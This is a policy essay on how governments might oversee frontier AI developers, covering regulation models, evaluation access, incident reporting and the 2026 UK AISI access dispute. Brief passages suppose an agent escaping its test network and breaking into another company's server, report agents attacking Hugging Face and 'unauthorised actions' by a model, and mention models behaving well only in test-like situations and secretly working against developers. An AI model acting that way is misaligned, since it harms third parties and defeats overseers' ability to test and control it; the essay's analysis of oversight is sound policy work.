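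Support for this agenda comes from a small group with a stake in it. Gekker and colleagues consulted just over 20 experts, and three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to laboratories and governments. They disclose that partnerships could expand its market. RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, had independent reviewers check the paper for such influence. The rankings also favour big spending less than the agenda might suggest, since deterrence and joint investment are among the ten most important priorities but not among the six most cost-effective. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports is on both lists, so it has the best claim to come first.

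### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 analysis by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gradually take control of AI laboratories without buying them, using more "policy levers" as officials grew more worried about national security. The analysis describes thirteen groups of levers but does not recommend any of them. The mildest involve closer monitoring, and others let the government limit a laboratory's customers, restrict how it uses computing power, vet its staff or buy its shares.

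Its main argument is that the government doesn't need to own a laboratory to control it. The government mostly wants control over cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology, and it can get this while leaving the commercial business alone. Full nationalisation would mean taking laboratories from companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, against fierce legal resistance and a long-standing American preference for private competition.

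One reader, Akash, objected that these obstacles matter only while the government sees AI as a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the law and the cost. The reply was that politicians are less alarmed than AI researchers, would take perhaps three to five years to catch up, and would try smaller steps in the meantime. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise says that total state control depends on how governments see the risk and on leaps in the technology.

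The events of 2026 fit the prediction fairly well. The June order restricted who could use a model, and OpenAI told the government which partners would get GPT-5.6 first. The August framework reportedly limits access to a model during review. But the government gave up its control over Fable 5 after 18 days. Officials seem to take control in a crisis and then release it, which is less orderly than the steady escalation the analysis describes.

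Supporters of partnership say gradual control avoids the disruption of a state takeover. But each step may be too small to prompt a debate in Congress, even if the steps together give the president great influence over an industry.

### Secrecy, power and allies

Secrecy makes a security agency's mistakes hard to find. Developers can't fix a weakness that officials won't describe, and their competitors can't learn from it. Judges may not help much, since they often defer to the executive on security. A divided appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national-security grounds for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

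Defenders of secrecy can point out that publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and that the intelligence committees in Congress can examine secrets in private. Committee members could find out whether officials had abused a power, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a jailbreak is dangerous and would probably rely on the agencies for that. Letting the scientists at NIST's testing centre see the evidence and publish a short conclusion would be a better check, at least on technical questions.

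A partnership would also give a few people a great deal of power. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are all presidential appointees who report to the president. If they can decide which models go on sale and who gets them first, they can favour companies that please the White House. Competitors could also misuse an emergency power that has no published criteria. In June, a warning from Amazon, which also develops models, led to the withdrawal of a rival's product, though no public evidence shows that Amazon had a bad motive.

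The usual reply is that power is already concentrating inside the companies. Stix and colleagues describe how a developer could use advanced AI to speed up its own research, gain power without outsiders noticing, and eventually threaten democratic institutions. Government access would make this harder to hide. But they note that most of their concerns would remain if a laboratory came under soft nationalisation. The state would then share the hidden power, so the argument supports oversight by Congress and the courts more than by intelligence agencies.

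Allies have the most reason to dislike the June order. Its licence requirement covered every foreign person, so a programmer in Toronto faced the same restriction as a Russian military intelligence officer. When Lutnick relaxed the rule for Mythos 5, Anthropic said the first organisations to regain access were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Hospitals and power companies in allied countries had to wait, though they face many of the same attackers. The White House also reportedly kept British government testers from accessing advanced models for a time.

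Supporters can answer that this was a poor use of the power rather than a flaw in the idea. American intelligence agencies have shared secrets with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades, and a licence could exempt trusted organisations in those countries from the start. Every exemption would create another place where a model might leak, which is presumably why officials began with none. But an ally that can lose access to a model overnight has a reason to buy elsewhere, and Washington has no control over who uses a model it didn't help to build.

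## The case for matching the arrangement to the task

Supporters of graded engagement would vary the arrangement with the task. An intelligence agency may be the best body to warn a developer about foreign spies, but it would be a poor choice for checking whether a model's training data infringes copyright. One company might therefore share its models under a testing agreement, report accidents under a statute and hire a private auditor for routine checks.

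Governments already mix instruments in this way, but without much of a plan. Supporters want rules for choosing an instrument and for moving a company to a stricter one. Their proposals differ mainly in the criteria those rules would use.

### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out the best-known version of this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), long before anyone regulated AI developers. Their enforcement pyramid matches the regulator's response to the company's conduct. The regulator starts by trying to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because the regulator should settle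 most cases through persuasion.

Persuasion takes few resources and suits companies that mean to comply, but other companies will ignore a request unless something worse can follow. Each measure therefore depends on the threat of a harsher one. A warning works because a fine may follow, and a fine works because the company could lose its licence. A regulator that can only revoke licences is also weak, because everyone knows it won't close a company over late paperwork.

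The EU AI Act comes fairly close to a pyramid. The AI Office can talk to a provider, demand documents, evaluate its model, fine it and have the model withdrawn. The American government has far fewer options between the mildest and the harshest. In June 2026 it went from testing Anthropic's models by agreement to issuing an export order that led the company to shut down two of them.

Critics can object that a pyramid depends on repeated dealings between the regulator and the company. A regulator learns how a company responds to a warning by sending one and waiting. That is reasonable for a leaking pipe, but not for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. If the danger is great enough, the regulator can start higher up the pyramid, but it then has to judge the risk before it has seen much of the company's conduct.

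### What a fine has to be worth

A simple formula shows how the bottom and top of the pyramid work together. Suppose a developer cooperates with a regulator if

c < pF + V

where c is the cost of cooperating, p the chance that the regulator catches a developer that doesn't cooperate, F the fine, and V the value of a good relationship with the regulator, such as expert testing or early warnings about hackers.

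California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the EU's usual maximum for large companies is 3% of turnover. The other numbers in this example are invented. Cooperation costs the developer $5 million, and its turnover is $20 billion, so a 3% fine would be $600 million.

| Fine (F) | Chance of being caught (p) | Expected fine (pF) | The developer cooperates if the relationship (V) is worth |
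|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5 | $0.5 million | More than $4.5 million |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million | More than $4 million |
| $600 million | 0.01 | $6 million | Anything, even nothing |
| $600 million | 0.005 | $3 million | More than $2 million |

The small fine makes little difference. Even if the regulator caught every violation, refusing would save the developer $4 million, so only a valuable relationship would make it cooperate. The large fine is enough by itself to make the developer cooperate when the chance of being caught is 1 in 100, but not when that chance is below 1 in 120.

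This calculation favors the large fine because it assumes the regulator imposes the maximum. If the developer expects a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine at p = 0.01 falls to $600,000, close to the result for the small fine at p = 0.5. By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced a fine against any model developer, so companies had little to base an estimate on.

The chance of being caught and the value of the relationship also affect each other. A company that trusts a regulator tells it more, which makes later violations easier to find. Suppose a heavy-handed penalty destroys that trust, so that V drops to zero and p falls from 0.01 to 0.005. A developer that used to cooperate would now refuse, even though the fine hasn't changed. This is a good reason to start with persuasion even when a large fine is available.

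### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, describes four ways to protect advanced models from theft, misuse and tampering. It presents these as alternatives for policymakers, but the two government-run approaches are also divided into levels.

| Model | Who runs it | What the obligations depend on | Most severe sanction |
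|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, under a new act of Congress | How much computation the developer used in training | Suspension of training or deployment |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies | How sensitive the government's data is, and how much harm a compromised model could do | Loss of the authorisation |
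| Industry certification | A consortium with members from leading developers | Membership; the same standards apply to all who join | Loss of the certificate, with publicity |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | What the company chooses | None |

Under the enforced standards, a developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to plan for attacks by foreign states and let government specialists try to break into its systems. Developers that used between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations would have a yearly audit, and those that used fewer could certify themselves. Mitch and colleagues offer these thresholds only as illustrations.

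Their enforcement steps closely resemble the pyramid. A developer that fails an audit gets a corrective plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure or 90 days for a moderate one. If it doesn't, fines start at $100,000 for faults such as gaps in documentation. For systemic failures they start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continues. The regulator could then halt training or deployment. Total fines might be capped at 2% of annual revenue, which a company with $20 billion in revenue would reach after 78 days of daily fines.

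Under federal authorisation, developers would need approval to sell their models to the government. A developer whose model handles personnel records would need only baseline protections, while one whose model analyses Top Secret intelligence would need the strictest. An accredited outside assessor would check these protections, and the developer would have to renew its approval, for example every two years. The requirements wouldn't apply to developers that don't sell to the government.

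Joining an industry certification scheme is voluntary, but its rules bind members. A committee would review each member's audit and list certified models in a public register. In the arrangement that relies on self-regulation, agencies would help companies with particular problems. For example, the NSA or CISA could test a laboratory's defences, and a single federal office could handle its questions about threats.

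Mitch and colleagues expect enforced standards to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden on industry. They expect self-regulation to rank lowest on both. They don't recommend one model for every situation, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think the technology is.

The case studies, which come from American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and defence, give little support for relying on promises that nobody checks. The electricity industry had voluntary reliability rules for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's own standards body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections, such as a second login step.

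Legal powers often failed for lack of staff or attention. The US health department is supposed to protect patient data at more than a million organisations, but it lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose. A 2020 review found that officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in over a decade. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to watch, so it might manage with a small staff if it could hire the right people.

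The case studies are better evidence of how schemes fail than of which scheme works best. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on actual security to compare the schemes' results, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI laboratories.

### Who should write which test

The government's role in an evaluation can vary with the test. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew on nine inspection regimes in other industries. In those regimes, public bodies tended to be more involved in running tests and judging the results where the risks were high and the information sensitive, although too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient.

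Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, adapted that framework to the earlier job of designing a test. They compare four ways to do it:

- A government safety institute designs the test itself. It can use classified information and is independent of the developers, but the work is expensive and does nothing to build up a wider industry of testers.
- The institute designs the test jointly with outside specialists whom it hires. It gains their expertise but has to spend time coordinating the work.
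- The institute or an AI company gives grants to independent groups. They can experiment and repeat each other's work, but officials have less control over its quality.
- The AI company designs the test. It knows the model best and can work cheaply, but it benefits from an easy test.

CAISSI and Scale AI came close to joint design with their chemistry benchmark.

Thurnherr and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing among these methods, though they say there are nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test, and whether the test's designer has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

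The criteria are used to sort candidates in two steps. The first is to identify who is capable of designing the test. For example, a group without security clearances is ruled out if the test needs secret information. The second is to find the most suitable of the remaining candidates. Officials ask who would produce an effective test fastest and whether that candidate is independent enough. If the candidate's interests differ from the public's, officials also ask whether they themselves could detect a faulty test.

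The process leads to different arrangements for two tests about biological weapons. The first would examine whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. It would use extensive access to the model and possibly classified information, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government. The second would measure how much a model helps people who have only public information. It needs biologists but probably not classified information, so they suggest that government fund several outside groups to run it and perhaps require AI companies to design their own tests that others can verify.

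They reach the same conclusion for tests that look for cyber misuse by questioning a model from outside, because much of the necessary knowledge is unclassified and many experts work outside government. The classified cyber benchmarks in Order 14409 therefore seem suitable for some tests but unnecessarily restrictive for others.

Urgency can override the rest of the scheme. If serious harm could occur soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would have whoever can finish first develop one. That may well be the AI company, which also has the strongest conflict of interest. Officials would then need enough expertise to verify the company's test.

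### Who should learn what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the type of information determine who receives it. Details of how a developer builds and uses its models, including upcoming training runs, data and computing resources, and model design, would go only to government. Information about dangers and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society. This covers test results, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses, and the measures a company takes to prevent them.

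This division is meant to protect trade secrets without hiding dangers. A competitor might learn that a certain kind of agent can steal passwords, for example, but not how its rival trained the agent. Only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' reports. Kolt and colleagues would also allow some reports to reach competitors and experts without the developer's name, though government bodies that can keep the information secure would still see it.

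Different government agencies might also receive different reports, with those about hacking going to a cybersecurity agency and those about pathogens to a biosecurity agency. Kolt and colleagues want each recipient to be able to protect the information, understand it, act on it and remain impartial. They admit that governments would need time and talent to build these abilities.

But the categories overlap. A technique for making a model refuse harmful requests is a safeguard, which other developers should learn about, but it is also part of how the company built the model, which only government should see. Kolt and colleagues give examples from cybersecurity and biology but no precise rule. They also don't specify how soon a company should report an event.

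The scheme could be voluntary or compulsory. In a voluntary version, developers might pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. A statute could instead make the scheme compulsory, penalise false reports and give companies some protection from liability for what they reveal.

### From national rules to an allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions, of which the most ambitious would train frontier models itself:

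- National regulation would apply to training runs above a threshold of computation, at first about 10²⁶ operations.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards, inspect compliance and help countries share the benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop exports of advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified.
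- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites.

National regulation would become stricter over time. A developer would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval to start. Similarly, a developer could first have to share safety results, then have its model independently tested, and later need government approval to release it.

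Access to chips connects the four institutions. A government could stop a developer that rejected regulation from accumulating the chips it needed, and the chips agreement would put the same pressure on countries. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many of the steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by only one to three companies in the world. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training AI takes physical resources, and that by 2030 a single run could need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

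Belfield admits that the case weakens if developers learn to train powerful models with much less computation or spread the work across many small sites. He also built partly on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded four months after Belfield wrote. He expected the process to take years or decades, with early steps creating pressure for later ones, but in the United States that pressure was too weak to save the order.

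### An agent leaves its test environment

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent on an isolated network. The agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. All these proposals predate the summer of 2026, when real agents did similar things, so the table depends partly on how one interprets the proposals.

| Scheme | Who hears from the developer | What they learn |
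|---|---|---|
| RAND: enforced standards | The regulator, within 72 hours of discovery if the incident is significant | What happened; the public later sees annual trends without company names |
| RAND: federal use | The FedRAMP office, if the developer already holds an authorisation | What happened and how the developer will fix it |
| RAND: industry certification | The consortium, promptly, if the developer is certified | What happened; the public may hear if the developer fails to fix the cause |
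| RAND: self-regulation | Whoever the developer chooses | What the developer chooses |
| Thurnherr and colleagues | A public body, if it requires reports on companies' evaluations | A full report on the test; the public gets a redacted one |
| Kolt and colleagues | Government, participating developers and independent experts | All learn what the agent did and which safeguards failed; only government also gets details of the model's design and training |
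| Belfield | The national regulator, which may tell partner institutes abroad | The results of safety tests, probably including the escape |

Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is about how the regulator should respond, not who should report. They also wanted public-interest groups to see the regulator's information, partly to stop the regulator from making private deals with companies. That would give outsiders more information than any scheme in the table, but it would be hard to apply to a report that explained how to repeat the attack.

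Kolt and colleagues' scheme fits the event best. Their list of cyber incidents includes a system gaining access to an unauthorised network, and other developers could use the report to check their own test environments. RAND's list of significant incidents covers the event less clearly, because Mitch and colleagues were mainly thinking of attacks on developers. A company could argue that an attack by its own agent on someone else doesn't count, or leave it for the quarterly report on lesser problems.

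The 72 hours also start only at discovery, and EU commissioner Virkkunen pointed out that developers don't always know what their agents are doing. Belfield's reports on data-centre use wouldn't necessarily solve this, since an auditor would see whether chips were running but not what they were computing.

None of these schemes guarantees that the company whose server the agent entered would hear about it. Other laws might require the developer to tell that company, but a reporting scheme for AI agents should probably prioritize telling the victim, which may still have time to limit the damage.

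### Who moves a developer to another grade

Whoever assigns the grades has considerable power over the companies. Grading by computation limits that power, because the same threshold applies to everyone. Under RAND's enforced standards, a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the thresholds. Officials would then have less opportunity to single out a company they disliked.

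But computation is a crude measure of danger. Belfield accepts it because governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it. Computation also doesn't measure conduct, so a developer whose agent had broken into a server would stay in the same tier. RAND's regulator could inspect that developer more often, but this would bring back the discretion the threshold was supposed to limit. The regulator would also rely on developers to report how much computation they had used, and RAND's case studies give good reason to check those reports.

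Grading by expected harm should be more accurate. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, want each tier to specify in advance which safeguards and responses apply, so that nobody has to invent them in a crisis. Someone still has to estimate the harm, and Caputo and colleagues note that organisations do this in different, sometimes incompatible ways. A developer also has an interest in a low estimate. Giving the decision to one official has its own problem, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out about the NSA director's role under Order 14409.

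The schemes that grade by task or information give agencies and developers more discretion than they appear to. In Thurnherr and colleagues' process, an agency could keep a test for itself by classifying the information behind it. In Kolt and colleagues' scheme, a developer could withhold an embarrassing safeguard failure from competitors and independent experts by describing it as a detail of its model's design.

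Conduct is probably the hardest to grade, because officials have to decide whether a company made an honest mistake. The officials who work with the company every week know the most about this. They could recommend a change of grade and leave the decision to a separate body that published its reasons and heard appeals. RAND's board might make these decisions, although a president who appointed its members could influence whom it punished.

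### Whether the top step is believable

A regulator can close a chemical plant if other plants make the same product. Closing a frontier AI developer would be harder, because there are few such developers and one model may have hundreds of millions of users, possibly including the government. Under RAND's plan for federal use, an agency that had organised its work around a model would suffer if FedRAMP revoked the model's authorisation. When FedRAMP was slow to approve cloud services, some agencies used services it hadn't approved.

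The order against Anthropic is the best evidence that a government will take drastic action. But the government published no criteria for it, so other developers couldn't learn from it how to avoid a similar order. The European Union has published detailed enforcement steps but has no record of using the severe ones against a model developer.

Legal requirements can also lapse. The law behind the American security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, and officials could no longer enforce them. A developer that thought an AI statute would lapse in the same way might wait for it to expire.

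The sanctions in the voluntary schemes are weaker. Losing an industry certificate hurts a developer only if its customers care about the certificate. Under Kolt and colleagues' rule of reciprocity, a developer that stopped reporting would lose access to other companies' reports, but one with a large research staff might not miss them. The deposit would give such a developer more to lose, if it were large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

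Belfield's threat to withhold chips is much stronger, since no frontier developer can keep growing without them. But a developer could still use the chips it already had, and a government might not want to hold back its own leading company while foreign rivals expanded. Limiting new chips for a few months may therefore be a more believable threat than a permanent ban. It would delay the developer's next model but leave its current products running for the people who depend on them.

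## Evaluation: whether voluntary access is dependable

Someone has to find out what a model can do before officials can fine its developer or cut off the developer's supply of chips. In Britain and the United States, government testers depend on the developer to give them access to the model.

Supporters of testing agreements say trust gets government testers better access than a law would, because companies share more when they expect help rather than penalties. In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial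 Intelligence* (2026).

Critics say this access fails when it matters most, because a company can withdraw it for the model that worries the testers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor action if the company and the government disagree about the model's safety. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

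British politicians have argued about this since the institute's first year. In 2024, after Politico reported that the institute couldn't get access to some models before release, a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that refused, according to Computer Weekly and WiredGov. In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A financial regulator can oversee a bank's chatbot this way, but an unreleased model has no point of use yet.

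### Britain's access in September and October 2026

In early September 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed this on the record in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and de Zoete told Parliament the same.

UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro describes this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute told Parliament in a letter that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump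 Policy*). Both accounts can be true, since the institute could have known whom Anthropic had excluded without knowing why.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. This suggests that the government had some say over who got the model, though it doesn't prove that officials had told Anthropic to keep it from the British.

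Press reports in the following days relied on unnamed sources. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), the Financial Times' sources said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside UK AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

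On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Its two anonymous sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies refused to comment, and the White House didn't answer reporters' questions. The office very probably made the request, but nobody involved had acknowledged it under their own name.

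Its scope is less clear. Kelly connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. The official could still be right if American testers had gone first each time and finished early enough for the British to follow. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, points to the same sequence in the June executive order.

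Going second would do UK AISI little harm if CAISI finished its review quickly, but CAISI may be too small to do so. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. If CAISI took most of the time before a launch, UK AISI might have none left for its own review.

It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. The administration restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June. When it relaxed the restrictions, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). A company in that position could easily feel that it had to comply with a government request.

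The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its policy. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said on the record that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including at the UN General Assembly and at Dumfries House in Scotland. But Argon is a Google model, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had also never confirmed a general loss of access before Narayan announced its return.

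Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been on the market since 1 September. Better evidence came in December, when UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested before release. That confirms access to OpenAI's models had resumed, but not access to Anthropic's. Narayan didn't promise that the access would last, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

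### Whether a law would have helped

The episode confirms the critics' main fear, because UK AISI lost access to a model with relaxed safeguards, the kind government testers most need to see. De Zoete could fairly answer that UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra that month, but a good record with one company doesn't make up for missing another company's most dangerous model.

Parliament's limited power abroad weakens the case for a British statute, however. If Politico was right, the White House stood in the way, and Parliament has no authority over it. The MPs' report acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

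Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain. A developer whose own government told it not to share a model would then have to disobey that instruction or leave the British market. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, so a ban on selling it in Britain would have cost the company nothing. The EU's power to compel an evaluation could run into the same conflict, though leaving its larger market would cost a developer more.

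A statute would help more if the company itself were reluctant to give access. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic kept back the next version because UK AISI had recently published an account of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, and the restriction to American customers is a simpler explanation. But if companies can choose their testers, a safety body that publishes bad news cannot be sure it will see the next model, and a legal right of access would remove that uncertainty.

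The MPs would keep UK AISI as a technical adviser and create a separate regulator. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training or prohibit a release. Engineers could still talk frankly to UK AISI's scientists, who would have no power to punish their employer, but how frankly would depend on what the scientists passed on. The MPs want UK AISI's evidence to inform ministers' decisions about acceptable risk, so a cautious company might be as guarded with UK AISI as with the regulator.

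The government had not taken up the proposal by the start of December. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

### What a sound test needs

A safety body with access to every model may still learn little unless its testers have enough time, the right version of the model, a way to switch off its safeguards and some knowledge of how the developer trained it. UK AISI's evaluation of Astra shows what such access can reveal. Two OpenAI models, working without human help, took control of a simulated company network that the institute had built as its hardest cyber test.

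The time outside testers get before a release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a UK cybersecurity test, in just over five hours. That was presumably its fastest run, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours.

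Suppose that testers had only one week (168 hours) and one copy of the network. At 42.6 hours a run, they could finish three runs. If a model failed all three, they still couldn't confidently rule out a success rate as high as 63%, because a model that succeeds that often will fail three runs in a row about 5% of the time. After ten failures in ten runs, that figure would fall to 26%. Testers can save time by running several copies at once if they have enough computers and the developer allows such heavy use of the model.

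Short tests also tend to err in the developer's favour, since a model may fail because it ran out of time or money. According to MLex, UK AISI has warned that cheap evaluations can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model and so distort decisions about its release. On the Zero Energy test, the median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which any government could afford. But the test took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. A safety body that gets every model promptly may still run out of tests that are hard enough.

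The version matters because models change quickly. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while both versions of Astra succeeded in every completed run. An agreement covering only a company's major releases could miss a change this large if it came in an update or in a model the company used internally.

OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. To tell a developer whether its protections are adequate, a safety body must repeat the test with the safeguards on, and many pre-release schedules probably don't leave time for both tests.

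UK AISI published several other limits on its results. The simulated network had automated protection but no human defenders, some Windows security features were off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models an easier start than intended. Real networks may therefore be harder to attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. UK AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with improved tools, more money or a human guiding them.

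Testers need information about training mainly to interpret results. A model trained on a test's answers may reproduce them instead of solving the problem. This is less likely with Zero Energy, which was new, but it is a serious problem with older or public tests. Training records can also show whether the developer trained the model to behave well in situations that resemble tests. If so, good behaviour during an evaluation would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

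OpenAI has promised this kind of information to four private organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations will receive source code, training data, copies of a model saved during training, and access to OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

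No law required OpenAI to let outsiders see this much, so the arrangement is good evidence for supporters of voluntary access. But OpenAI made the agreements after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and said the agreements would help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Political pressure may have motivated it as much as trust did. OpenAI also chose the evaluators, which it could not do under a law that gave a safety body the same access.

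Greater access also carries risks, because a spy could steal a model's source code or weights from any outsider who has them. RUSI (2026) held workshops that produced a matrix of the security risks of different types of access and ways to reduce them. A safety body will probably have more success asking for what a particular test requires than asking for everything, especially if it has to persuade the developer.

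### How evaluation standards are written

A written standard could save testers from negotiating these conditions for every model. It could specify how many days they get, which versions they see and how they report results. How much it would help depends on who writes it and whether anyone has to follow it.

| | Who drafts | Who votes | Legal effect of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance | NIST staff, with advice from a consortium and public comments | Nobody; NIST decides | None by itself, but a statute or contract can refer to it |
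| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society | Nobody votes on the text; the Commission and a board of member states assess it | A signatory can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act |
| EU harmonised standard | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | The national bodies, whose votes have different weights | The law presumes compliance with the duties it covers, once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal |
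| Papers of the international network | Staff of the member institutes | No formal vote; members look for consensus | None |

NIST set up its consortium in early 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members contribute research and comments, but NIST publishes the guidance under its own name. Companies can ignore the guidance without breaking a federal rule, though state laws give it some indirect force. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Even so, detailed NIST guidance on testing would not require a developer to give CAISI a model.

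The EU's Code has more legal weight, although nobody voted on its text. Its chairs revised several drafts after hearing from nearly a thousand participants, and held separate workshops with model developers. Civil-society groups complained that this gave the companies too much influence. The developers knew most about what testing their models would involve, but they also had an interest in keeping the tests cheap. The finished Code expects signatories to give evaluators adequate time, access and information, so it comes closest to making the conditions for a sound test obligatory.

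Harmonised standards go through a more formal process. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, committees of experts draft it, and the public can comment before the national bodies vote. Many of the experts work for companies, because small organisations can't spare the time to serve on a committee for years. The process is also slow. The Commission's first request on AI concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and late standards were one of its reasons for postponing the rules on those systems. Committees working at this pace could hardly keep up with frontier models, which solved a new cyber test the first time UK AISI ran it.

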